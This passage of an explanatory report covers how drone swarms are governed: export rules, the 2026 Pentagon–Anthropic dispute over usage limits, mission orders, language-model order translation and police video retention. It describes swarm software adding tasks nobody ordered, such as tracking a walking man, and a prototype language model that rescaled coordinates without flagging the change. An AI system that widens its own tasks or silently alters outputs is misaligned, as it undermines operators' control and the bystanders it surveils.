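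| Portuguese army, with an added function that formats positions for artillery | State Department licence | Review as military aircraft, then a licence or a more restricted exception |
| Chinese army research institute, ordinary cameras | Refusal under the arms embargo | Commerce licence, probably refused |

The first row depends heavily on one paragraph of the Munitions List. In 2026 Commerce made it easy to export a single drone with a 40-minute flight time, but under that paragraph the software that makes twenty of them work together may still count as a munition. A maker that follows only the August rule could break the law by emailing its software to a fire station in Portugal.

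Export licensing works best when an identifiable company with a reason to obey sells the product openly. It is much weaker once the product is abroad. The seller can promise that a foreign fire service will use the swarm for rescues, but the licensing department has few ways to monitor what happens if an army borrows it. Licensing also does nothing about misuse at home, because a sale to a domestic police force is not an export.

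### European and Chinese rules, and published code

The EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, requires authorisation to export listed goods outside the Union. The 2025 edition of its list contains the limits that the United States dropped in August. It covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can cope with gusts of 46.3 km/h. A European version of the fire service's quadcopter would therefore need an export authorisation if it could cope with those gusts, though a general authorisation covers exports to close partners such as the United States, Britain and Japan. The list has no separate entry for swarming, so European law may be looser than American law on swarming, even though it is now stricter on the aircraft.

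The regulation also has a catch-all for unlisted goods with a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. But it defines military end use mainly as building, testing or maintaining military equipment. An army that flies a civil camera drone exactly as delivered may fall outside that definition. Only national controls or sanctions would then stop the sale.

China's export rules cover the buyer's purpose more broadly. China requires licences for certain drones and parts, such as some engines, infrared cameras and lasers. Since September 2024 it has also forbidden the export of any civil drone, listed or not, if the exporter knows or should know that the buyer will use it for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. If enforced, this ban would stop a Chinese maker from selling the camera swarm to a foreign reconnaissance unit, which the American civil rules and the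 EU list would not always do. But the controls are hard to enforce, and Chinese parts have remained common in both Russian and Ukrainian drones, partly because small components pass through traders in third countries.

None of these systems has much effect on code that anyone can download. Commerce's rules generally exclude software published without restrictions on further copying, and the EU list has a similar exemption. ITAR also exempts information in the public domain, but the State Department has long held that a person needs its approval before putting controlled technical data there. The company Defense Distributed fought the department in court over this requirement after posting files for 3D-printed guns.

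A developer who uploads a capable swarm controller could commit an offence if the software meets the Munitions List definition, but prosecution would not remove the copies other people already have. Open-source autopilots have already been used in war. A maker that combines a public autopilot with its own closed orchestration software can usefully protect only the orchestration software.

### What a supplier can forbid

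A contract can set limits that no export law contains. The maker might license the fire service to search for people, map fires and inspect damage, but not to follow a suspect, and require the police to get their own licence before borrowing the drones. If the fire service breaks the terms, the maker can sue or stop sending updates. But the maker usually needs flight records to discover a breach, and a reconnaissance unit will classify its records. If a buyer resells the system and the new owner misuses it, the maker may have a claim only against the original buyer, unless the contract required that buyer to pass on the same terms.

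In 2026 the Pentagon and the company Anthropic had a major dispute over such terms. It concerned Anthropic's language model Claude, which the Pentagon had used since 2024. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon says it has no plans for either use.

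President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under a federal procurement statute. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, and it won the first ruling in one and lost the first ruling in the other. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and barred the administration from enforcing its wider ban on Claude.

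On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the other case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but found that it had not met the strict test for a pause. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic lost access to Pentagon contracts and defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could use it elsewhere and other agencies could still buy it.

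Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three appeal judges at a hearing on 19 May questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth. In late August a federal judge blocked the blacklist while the D.C. Circuit case was still open. The Pentagon nevertheless kept the supply-chain label, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026), dated 3 September. The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. They do not directly decide whether a supplier may set its own terms, so neither ruling gives makers of swarm software a general answer.

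The government's position rests largely on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a use, but the public has no such power over a company's management. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. There is also a practical concern, because an army that buys from hundreds of suppliers cannot easily fight under hundreds of different sets of rules, and a commander who plans a search around twenty drones needs to know that they will take off.

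A maker can reply that it knows where its product fails and should not have to sell it for a job it considers unsafe. "All lawful purposes" restricts little where few laws apply, and Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review. The government can also buy elsewhere or write its own software. This argument is weaker when the supplier's product is far better than its rivals' or the army already depends on it, because a refusal then works more like a veto. The Pentagon's response has a similar problem, since the designation also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the department.

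An army that dislikes a limit on how it may use the software has time to find another supplier if both sides must sign the limit before delivery. If the maker instead adds the limit after delivery and enforces it by shutting the program down, a patrol may lose its map in the middle of a mission.

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, addresses that danger by requiring national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order covers subcontractors, so a small supplier of recognition software for a larger firm's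 swarm could lose its place. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

The memorandum plainly rules out a remote off switch in a military swarm, but its effect on contractual limits is harder to judge. A clause that forbids the swarm to select targets gives the maker a legal claim but no means of stopping the drones, so it arguably leaves the government's control intact. An official could still treat the clause as a power to "prevent use". A single refusal in negotiations would hardly amount to a repeated pattern, but few small suppliers could afford to test that in court.

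The memorandum does not cover a city fire service, which can therefore accept an off switch controlled by the maker. The service should think hard before doing so, because a billing dispute or a false alarm at the maker's office could ground its drones during a search.

### Locks in the product

Technical locks are meant to make a forbidden use impossible, so that nobody has to detect it afterwards. The most common is signed software. The maker uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for each approved version of the program, and the drone's start-up code runs only versions with a valid signature. This would stop a police technician from running an altered program on borrowed quadcopters, but not from misusing the approved one.

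Signing also slows urgent fixes, which have to wait for whoever holds the key. If the maker goes bankrupt, there may be nobody to sign them. Giving the owner the key removes this delay but also removes the maker's control. An army that wants to swap mission software between vendors probably needs to hold the keys itself.

A maker can go further and produce separate civil and military builds. The civil build would leave out functions such as formatting positions for artillery or steering around air defences, so a borrower could not switch them on in a menu. Separate builds also keep military features from placing the civil product under the stricter Commerce entry. The military build may fall under a separate entry, which covers software specially designed to operate military aircraft, according to the copy of the control list on the website Base.

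A separate civil build gives the maker a second product to test, document and patch. If a security flaw appears in the shared code, the maker has to fix and check it twice, and customers on the build patched later stay exposed for longer. Separation also does not solve the Munitions List problem, because the civil build still avoids collisions and adapts in flight.

To be surer of staying outside the swarming entry, the maker could offer an export version in which each drone flies a fixed strip and only the operator can reassign work. The fire service would then lose some of what it is paying for. Each drone covers up to 1.44 square kilometres on a charge, so if one failed, that much of the valley would go unsearched until the operator noticed and sent another.

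Some makers may prefer to put weapon release in a removable module, with its own electronics and connector, and sell civil customers an aircraft without it. The Munitions List already treats bomb racks and the computers that manage weapons as separate items, so this design fits export law fairly well. Inspectors can also easily see whether the module is there. But a fire service may want to drop radios or life jackets during a rescue, which it can't do without the release mechanism, while a determined user can cheaply add a release from a hobby shop. The army's reconnaissance swarm never needs the module, because it contributes to an attack by supplying coordinates.

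All of these locks fail against someone who has the source code, the human-readable text from which engineers build the program. That person can delete the signature check or replace the maker's key, restore the functions missing from the civil build, and write a driver for a new release mechanism. If the drone's original computer still will not run the altered program, they can install a different one. A lock built into a chip makes this slower and more expensive, but it protects only that chip, not the copied code.

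The maker can keep control of the software by running the task-sharing program on its own servers and sending the drones only their instructions. But in a burnt valley with no mobile signal, the swarm might stop sharing out tasks when someone needs rescuing. An army would reject the arrangement for the same reason, and NSPM-11 would bar an American one from accepting it. An army with enough bargaining power will ask for the source code, and once it has the code, it can remove the maker's limits whenever it chooses.

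## Decide who may assign missions

Once an owner controls the swarm and its software, someone in the organisation has to decide who may send it out, and for what purpose. Otherwise anyone who can log in to the fire service's terminal can fly twenty camera drones over a town. Organisations usually control this with a mission order, which an authorised person issues and each drone checks before take-off.

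### Giving the right to task, checking it and taking it back

The fire service can divide the work among three people. The incident commander issues orders, the operator enters them and directs the swarm, and an administrator creates accounts but cannot start a mission. This prevents anyone from both granting the right to assign missions and using it. If a small station has only one of the three on duty at night, it could let that person launch a search for survivors alone. A commander would have to confirm the order within ten minutes, or the drones would return.

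Each person who may issue orders signs them with a secret digital key so that the drones can check them. Each drone checks that the signature belongs to someone on its list, that this person may order this kind of mission in this area, and that the order is still in force. If only the ground station made these checks, a technician could avoid them by using a second ground station. A signature identifies only the key that was used, so if a whole shift shares one key, the signature can't show which of them gave the order.

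Revoking the right to assign missions is harder than granting it, because the message has to reach drones that may be behind a ridge. Park, Jung and Kim (2026), in *LAEI*, describe a swarm whose supervising aircraft can reassign goals in flight. A drone that loses contact with the supervisor carries on with its last valid assignment until contact returns. This keeps a search going, but it also means that a drone that misses a cancellation keeps following the cancelled order. If the commander cancels a 35-minute order after ten minutes, such a drone can fly another 18 kilometres before the order expires.

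An expiry time limits the problem. The ground station could renew each drone's permission every three minutes, so a drone that missed a renewal would fly at most about 2.2 kilometres before its permission lapsed. In a valley with poor radio, though, drones with such short permissions would keep returning home from a search that nobody had cancelled. The fire service might reasonably choose ten minutes when lives are at stake, while a police force flying over a crowded street should probably choose a shorter time.

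### What a mission order must fix

A mission order must specify the purpose, area, time, permitted and forbidden actions, and who is accountable for the result. An order for the valley search might read as follows.

| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find people in the burnt valley and report their positions to rescue crews |
| Area | The rectangle on the attached map, 4 km by 5 km, up to 100 m above the ground |
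| Time | 14:10 to 14:45 today, with every drone on the ground by the end |
| Permitted | Sweep strips; send one drone for a closer look at a possible person, down to 10 m and for up to two minutes; relay radio messages |
| Permitted if the operator approves | Follow a person who is moving |
| Forbidden | Match faces or number plates; film through windows; send positions to anyone except rescue crews; accept tasks from another agency |
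| Accountable person | Incident commander M. Reyes |

Someone can check before launch whether an order like this is feasible. Dividing the 20 square kilometres equally gives each drone one to search, which takes 20 kilometres of flight, or just under 28 minutes. That leaves about seven minutes for the trip out and back and for closer looks, which is tight. If the commander drew a larger rectangle, the software would have to leave part of it unsearched, so the order should state which part to search last.

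No order can list everything a drone might do, so the software should refuse any action that appears on neither list and tell the operator, who can ask the commander to amend the order. The accountable party should be a named individual rather than a control room, so that a specific person can answer questions at an inquiry.

The army unit's order would have the same lines, and the most important would specify whether positions go to headquarters or directly to an artillery battery.

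### The Pentagon's contest for plain-language orders

Soldiers may not have the minutes needed to fill in such a form. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition for software that would let them give a swarm orders in ordinary speech or writing. The organisers are the Navy, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the aim as translating a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" across a whole fleet. The organisers offered up to $100 million and expected to make several awards.

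The contest runs in sprints of increasing difficulty, and vendors could enter only before the first. Those who fail a sprint drop out, while those who succeed can move straight to contracts for wider use. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that applications closed after 12 days, companies had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection, and the organisers planned to finish in six months. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, describes five phases. The early phases involve only code, later ones add real vehicles and sharing information about targets, and the last covers everything from "launch to termination".

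Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. That covers much of a mission order, but not who is accountable or who may receive the results. The software would have to get this information elsewhere, such as from the speaker's login, and would need a way to tell the authorised speaker from background voices.

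The guidance to companies also covers broken radio links. The software must give operators a realistic picture of their communications, "preventing false assumptions of control", according to the text quoted by Breaking Defense. For example, an operator who calls off a mission needs to know which drones received the message.

Accounts of who assigned a task can easily differ, as they did after a related test called Swarm Forge. On 8 January, one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both descriptions might be true if the human picked the tanks and the drone only located them again. But Directive 3000.09 would classify the weapon differently under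 each description, and a written order would settle which one was right.

On 19 November 2026 the department announced progress on the program, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department named no winners and promised to publish the results when the challenge ends. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could handle different kinds of vehicle. Neither account includes data on how often the software misunderstands an order.

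### From a spoken sentence to machine tasks

Suppose the fire service's operator says, "Check the houses by the river, but stay away from the school." The software must complete at least four steps before a drone moves, and any of them can distort the instruction.

1. **Speech to text.** Over engine noise, the software may drop "but stay away from" and keep "the school".
2. **Text to order.** It turns the words into a purpose, an area, a time and a list of actions. The operator gave no time and did not define "check", so the software must ask or guess.
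3. **Words to places.** It finds the houses, the river and the school on a map. The map may be older than the fire, or show two schools.
4. **Order to tasks.** It divides the work among the drones. "Stay away" has to become a distance, and it has to apply to the flight home as well.

Military phrases have the same gaps. One sample order in the guidance tells vehicles to hold position and await further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses. A sergeant who knows the plan can fill in both details, and so can a language model, but the model's answer may sound just as sure when it is wrong.

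Several people familiar with the Pentagon's drone swarm contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation because it makes errors, according to DroneDJ. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology in one bid would only translate a commander's words and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were expected to work on the whole project, DroneDJ reports. Google submitted a successful bid but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

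Limiting a model to translation is worthwhile because it keeps the model away from the controls, but the model can still cause harm. If it mistranslates an area, every drone will go to the wrong place, even if the drones follow the order perfectly. The best protection is probably for the software to show the finished order, with the boundary drawn on the map, and wait for the operator to accept it.

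*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a system of this kind performs in simulation. The operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for a possible fire. A language model at the ground station marks up to 15 points on an old aerial map and shows them to the operator. A fixed program divides the points among one to five drones. A smaller model on each drone examines the camera frames and reports those that seem to show the incident.

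The swarm located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (95.7%), which covered three commercial language models and four types of incident. A mission counted as a success if at least one reported frame showed the incident. The table gives the results for the 135 missions with three drones.

| Incident | Missions in which the swarm found it | Median share of reported frames that showed it |
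|---|---|---|
| Burning building | 86 of 90 | 68% |
| Wildfire | 15 of 15 | 57% |
| Vehicle collision | 11 of 15 | 74% |
| Oil spill | 15 of 15 | 95% |

The last column matters as much as the first. A typical mission returned 37 frames. At the wildfire rate, about 16 of them would be false alarms, and someone has to look at each one. (The shares for collisions and oil spills come from a second run, after the researchers refined the question they gave the drone's model.) Collisions were the hardest to find. The study did not test searches for people, but a person lying under a tree is smaller than a car and may be harder to find.

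Five of the 11 failures happened because the language model placed no point near the incident, so no drone went there. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but did not report it. An earlier prototype, in which the language model wrote the code that assigned routes, had a more worrying fault. One model rescaled the coordinates without flagging the change, which shifted every route. The researchers then had the fixed program assign routes instead.

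The study is limited because the researchers pasted the incidents into satellite pictures, left out wind, batteries and obstacles, and tuned the detection thresholds on the same maps they used for testing. They also involved no human operators and used one fixed written sentence for each type of incident, which never named a place. The results therefore show that a model can plan a sensible search from a vague request, but they provide little evidence of how often it would misread a hurried spoken one.

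The swarm saved time by choosing where to look. With five drones, photographing the whole map would have taken twice as long. Selective searching makes sense for a burning house, because the model can identify where the houses are. But people who have fled a wildfire could be anywhere, so the fire service's mission order should also require the swarm to cover the whole valley when searching for them.

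### Tasks that nobody ordered

Even a correctly understood order doesn't fully determine what a swarm will do, because the software can add tasks of its own. *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) describes a swarm whose task list has two parts, one for tasks from the mission operator and one for tasks the swarm discovers and adds as it works. Either kind of task can involve covering an area, verifying a sighting, tracking something, delivering an item or relaying radio signals.

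In the valley, a search could become a pursuit. A drone searching its strip gets a faint match under some trees, and the software creates a verification task. In Bychkov's model, verification takes a set number of separate observations, say three. A second drone arrives and makes the first observation. The man then starts to walk away, and the drone can complete its task only by following him. The software now has a moving object with an uncertain position, which is the normal starting point for a tracking task.

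The tracking formula gives the swarm a higher score for sending more drones. Progress in one step is *ay* / (*s* + *ay*), where *y* is the effort the swarm commits, *a* is how much information its sensors gather per unit of effort, and *s* is the initial uncertainty about the target's position. If *a* and *s* are equal, one unit of effort yields a score of 1/2, two units 2/3 and three units 3/4. Each added unit still raises the score, though by less than the one before, so drones that have finished their strips will tend to join in. Four of them may soon be following a man who does not want to be found, without a human having ordered it.

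Each step makes sense if the man is a confused survivor. But if he is a homeowner checking his property, or someone the police want to question, the fire service has carried out surveillance that was not in its order.

Bychkov's architecture gives the operator's tasks priority over self-generated ones, but this only determines which task gets a drone first. An idle drone could still take a task that the operator would have refused. The design also prevents later learning from changing certain functions, including collision avoidance and staying inside the geofence. Those functions would keep the drones from hitting each other or leaving the rectangle, but the drones could still follow the man anywhere inside it. Bychkov describes no step at which a human approves a self-generated task. The architecture is still theoretical, and its own timetable puts flight tests two to five years away, so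 its makers have time to add an approval step.

### Forbid them, list them or ask

An owner can apply one of three rules to self-generated tasks. The table shows how each would work during the valley search.

| Event | Forbid all | Allow listed types | Ask each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint match under trees | The drone reports it and flies on | A second drone goes at once | A second drone waits for an answer |
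| Person walks away | The drone stays on its strip | The drone follows only if the list includes following | The operator decides |
| 40 faint matches in 35 minutes | The operator must order every second look | No extra work | A request about every 50 seconds |

Forbidding all tasks that the drones assign themselves is the easiest rule to check, since every task in the records should trace back to a human. It suits police flights over a crowd, where an unwanted closer look does more harm than a missed one. In the valley, it would waste much of what the fire service paid for. Requiring approval each time is less safe than it seems compared with using a list, because an operator who gets a request every 50 seconds while also watching twenty drones will soon start approving them by habit.

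A list of allowed mission types works best for most searches, provided that its entries are narrow. An owner who permitted only "search and rescue" would leave the software to decide whether that includes tracking. *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018), a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, offers a useful level of detail. It breaks a mission into phases, then tactics, then smaller "plays" and algorithms. The tactics include efficient search, communication relay, monitor, track, harass and attack, and Giles uses the same library of tactics for a battle between swarms, a search for smugglers at sea and disaster relief. The fire service could permit efficient search and communication relay and leave the rest off its list.

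Limits on each task are not quite enough to prevent a long pursuit. The valley order allows a closer look of two minutes, in which a person can walk about 180 metres. If the software then treats the same person as a new sighting, it can start another closer look, and ten in a row make a 20-minute pursuit without any single task breaking a rule. The software could prevent this by recognising the person, but that requires the kind of identification the order is meant to avoid. A cruder limit, which needs no identification, is to make the swarm ask before it starts another closer look within 500 metres of the last one during the next ten minutes. This would briefly delay a closer look at a second survivor nearby.

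The fire service should list closer looks and radio relays as tasks the drones may take on without approval, set limits on both, and require approval before any drone follows a person. Face matching should stay forbidden even with the operator's approval, because it would change the mission's purpose.

### Orders that a machine can check

Drones can apply these rules only if someone writes them in a form that software can test. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for such rules, intended for AI agents in general. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a target and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or requires escalation. The fire service's rule on pursuit would read roughly "any drone; follow; a person; if the person is moving; require escalation".

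The file also records where it applies, when it starts and ends, and its version number, so an auditor can see what changed between versions. An exception must include its approver, reason and time limit. A checking program rejects files with missing parts or impossible dates. Mavračić describes a card for a planning assistant that coordinates military drones from several countries. The card prohibits autonomous attacks and requires escalation before anyone designates a target.

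The checking program can confirm that a file is complete, but not that its rules are wise or that the drones can apply them. The condition "if the person is moving" depends on a camera and a recognition program, and if the program mistakes a walking man for a swaying branch, the rule is never applied. Mavračić supports the proposal with worked examples in banking, medicine and defence, not with drone flights.

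A small program, separate from the planner, should check each task against the rules before it enters the auction. Mavračić expects that agents could read their cards and enforce the rules on themselves. For a swarm, a separate program would be safer, because the planner that proposes sending a drone after someone should not also decide whether that is allowed.

### When another agency wants the swarm

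Other agencies should be able to request a mission but not assign one. Suppose the police want help finding a suspect while the fire service is searching the valley. The incident commander can refuse, or can recall five drones and release them for a new mission under an order signed by a police officer. The suspect should not be added to the existing order, even though that would be quicker, because a fire officer would then be accountable for a police operation and the fire service's flight waiver may not cover the work.

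If both agencies fly at once, each drone can carry its owner's rules. In *Boundary Crossing*, an article promoting Policy Cards, Mavračić imagines three coalition drones that share one picture of a coastline while each obeys its own country's rules of engagement. Over the valley, a fire service drone would not follow a walking man, but a police drone beside it might be allowed to. The shared picture weakens this separation, because a sighting by the fire service could lead the police drone to pursue him. The agencies have to agree beforehand which sightings they will share, and write the agreement into both orders.

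Military drones need approval at a much higher level. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it, as the Insurrection Act does in some emergencies. Helping firefighters is not law enforcement, so the Act does not stop an army unit from searching for survivors, but the unit still needs a request from a civil authority and permission from the Pentagon. Directive 3025.18, on military support to civil authorities, lets a local commander respond at once to save lives when there is no time to ask. However, it requires the defense secretary's express approval for drones and does not authorise armed drones for such work. Guidance from 2018 delegated some approvals for unarmed flights, so a unit should check the current rules before it promises help.

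The National Guard usually works for a state's governor, and when it does, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to it. Pentagon policy can still apply to its drones. In 2013, for example, the defense secretary approved a California Air National Guard Predator flight over the Rim Fire near Yosemite to show firefighters where the flames were spreading. In Britain, a civil authority's request for military help normally goes to a defence minister.

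Tasks that the software sets itself are a particular risk on these missions. Federal law lets the military pass on information about crimes that it comes across during normal operations and fly reconnaissance for federal law enforcement agencies in certain kinds of cases, but it generally forbids troops to take a direct part in a search, seizure or arrest. If an army swarm looking for survivors films a man breaking into a house, the unit can probably report the sighting. If the software then follows him for 20 minutes and guides police officers to his car, soldiers may have joined in an arrest without anyone deciding that they should. An army unit that lends its swarm to the fire service should move "follow a person" to the forbidden list and have a rescue crew go after anyone who walks away.

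## Limit what the swarm records and keeps

Even when a search stays within its mission order, the drones film people who have nothing to do with it. Twenty cameras looking for survivors also record houses, gardens, cars and rescue crews, and copies of the video can remain for years after the fire. The owner has to decide which sensors run and where, what the drones discard in flight, what they send, how long to keep the remaining recordings, who may search them, and whether they may be used to train software.

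### What twenty cameras record together

If each camera produces 25 megabits of video per second, twenty drones flying for 40 minutes record about 13 hours of video, which takes up 150 gigabytes (20 drones × 2,400 seconds × 25 megabits, divided by eight to convert to bytes). If they fly high enough for each camera to see a strip 80 metres wide, instead of the 50 assumed earlier, they can sweep at most about 46 square kilometres.

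Such video can show many bystanders. DroneXL (2026), drawing on reporting by WIRED, describes a leaked archive of 20 San Francisco police drone flights covering about 71 kilometres. The video showed hundreds of people and vehicles, and dozens of faces were clear. The fire service's swarm can fly 576 kilometres in one mission, about eight times as far, though a burnt valley has fewer people in it than San Francisco.

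A swarm can also watch one place for much longer than a single drone. Twenty drones that relieve one another can film a street for up to 13 hours, or indefinitely if they recharge in turn. Police forces with waivers to fly several drones per pilot can already do this on a small scale. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article, advertises a function that sends a second drone to take over when the first runs low on battery. According to the trade association NIDV, the Dutch army's SPEAR project aims for a reconnaissance swarm that stays in the air continuously.

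The software can then combine the drones' views. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses an 80-metre strip in under a minute and leaves the first drone's view. If the next drone detects a walker at the same place and time, the software can treat the two sightings as the same person without recognising a face. Together, the short clips show a route, perhaps from a house to a clinic, and the address may be enough to identify the person.

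### Which sensors run, and where

Recording from take-off to landing could capture a survivor beside the road to the valley and helps investigators after a crash, but much of the filming happens over people who live under the flight path. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* cites a WIRED analysis of Chula Vista, where an average police flight potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the camera.

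San Francisco's policy required pilots to keep the camera on areas the mission required, but the leaked videos ran from take-off to landing. An ACLU analyst could see furniture and people through apartment windows in the videos, and noticed nobody on the ground who seemed aware of the drone. DroneXL prefers Montgomery County's practice of pointing the cameras at the horizon on the way to a call. The ACLU analyst thinks the San Francisco videos refute the argument for this practice, because a camera facing forward still films windows and rooftops. This objection is convincing for a city of tall buildings but less so for a rural valley. In either place, the drone can use its cameras to avoid obstacles on the way and overwrite the pictures immediately.

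Los Angeles police start recording when the drone reaches "the location or person of interest" and stop when the police interaction ends, according to LAPD's *Drone as First Responder*. This rule works well for a burglary, but at a demonstration the location of interest may be the whole crowd. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) reports that the force launched drones from this emergency-call programme 32 times over a protest on 28 March, starting three and a half hours before officers ordered people to disperse. A police lieutenant told The Intercept that the force records only when a crime is occurring, but also that it sometimes wants to see how big a crowd is.

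A camera's height and zoom matter as much as whether it is recording, because they determine how much detail it captures. If a 4K camera's view is 80 metres wide, each of the 3,840 pixels across the image covers about two centimetres, and a face 16 centimetres wide spans eight pixels. That may be enough to find a person but is normally too little to recognise one. If the camera sees 80 metres from a height of 60 metres, it sees about 13 metres from a height of 10, and the same face spans 46 pixels. Zooming in has the same effect without bringing the drone lower. Skydio says its X10 drone can identify an individual from more than 2,500 feet (760 metres), The Intercept reports. The mission order should therefore limit how much ground detail the camera captures, for example to no finer than two centimetres per pixel except during a permitted closer look.

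### What the drones discard and what they send

The radio link limits how much video the swarm can send. Twenty live feeds need 500 megabits per second, which is more than a temporary radio network in a valley is likely to carry. If each drone runs the recognition program on board and sends only a half-megabyte still image for each possible match, 40 matches total 20 megabytes. The operator can also request live video from one drone at a time.

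The drones could also store less video if each one kept only the last minute in memory, overwrote it continually, and saved a clip only when it found a possible person. Forty one-minute clips come to 7.5 gigabytes, or 5% of the full recording. The other 95% is never saved, so it cannot leak and nobody can demand it later for another purpose. Blurring faces before transmission adds only limited protection, because the time and position attached to a still can identify a resident outside their own house.

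However, a drone that discards video also discards whatever its recognition program missed. In the UAV-SwarmAgent simulations, drones sometimes flew over an incident without reporting it, and a person reviewing the full video might have spotted it. Recognition programs may also miss some people more often than others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) cites a study in which software that estimated heart rates from drone video failed in a third of recordings, and lists blood, dirt and skin tone among the factors that affected the software's performance.

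For the valley search, the drones should probably keep the full video, encrypted, until the incident commander closes the search, then delete it automatically unless someone is still missing. This lets searchers check the footage again for missing people without creating a permanent archive. The same exception isn't justified for a routine patrol over a town, where there is no missing person to find.

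### How long to keep the rest

Police forces differ widely on data retention. The table compares SFPD's draft order *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), NYPD's current policy *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), and The Intercept's account of practice in Los Angeles.

| Police force | Video with no value as evidence | Video relevant to a case |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (draft) | At most 30 days | At least two years |
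| New York | 39 months | 39 months, or longer for legal proceedings |
| Los Angeles | Indefinitely, if recorded | Indefinitely |

Storage is cheap enough that no one will have to delete much to save money. If the fire service flew one full mission a day and kept everything, it would hold 4.5 terabytes under a 30-day rule and about 178 terabytes under a 39-month rule, and a large city can afford to store either amount.

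Keeping video for a long time can help the people in it as well as the police. A defendant may need the video for an alibi, and someone who complains of mistreatment may not find a lawyer for months. Long retention can also help outsiders check what the police do. According to McNabb (2024), a California appeal court ruled that drone video from emergency calls is not automatically exempt from public records requests, though a journalist can obtain only video that still exists. But every extra month of storage increases the risk that thieves will steal the video, staff will carelessly leak it or officials will use it for new purposes.

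San Francisco's draft tries to satisfy both sides by separating evidence from everything else. This is sensible if the evidence category stays small, but it may not, because the draft counts anything relevant to a criminal, civil or administrative matter as evidence. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, call the draft "grossly inadequate" on privacy. Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, reports that the city's Police Commission was still developing the policy in November.

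The police defend the wider programme by its results. KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026) quotes an officer who gives drones much of the credit for a 20% fall in crime so far in 2026. A privacy advocate in the same report replies that crime also rises and falls in cities without large drone programmes. Even if the officer is right, the fall in crime supports flying drones but doesn't justify keeping the video, because a drone can help officers catch a thief even if the force deletes its footage of bystanders a month later.

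A fire service could delete everything after 30 days by default and let a named supervisor keep a clip longer by writing down the reason and an end date. It should keep some records longer because they show no people. For example, a map of the ground that smoke or trees hid from the cameras could show years later why a search missed someone.

### Who may search and share it

DroneXL reports that the San Francisco leak began when someone in the police department created a sharing link without an access code and set it to last a year, and that the link exposed live video from five drones for about six months. Commanders need to share video quickly during an emergency. The software can allow this while still requiring a code on every link and making the link expire when the mission order does.

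Access rules must also cover what authorised staff do with the footage. New York's policy limits access to officers with a specific need and prohibits sharing for immigration enforcement. Under the policy, police drones cannot perform facial recognition, but a footnote allows officers to run a still from the video through a separate facial recognition system. Telling residents only that the drones don't recognise faces would therefore mislead them.

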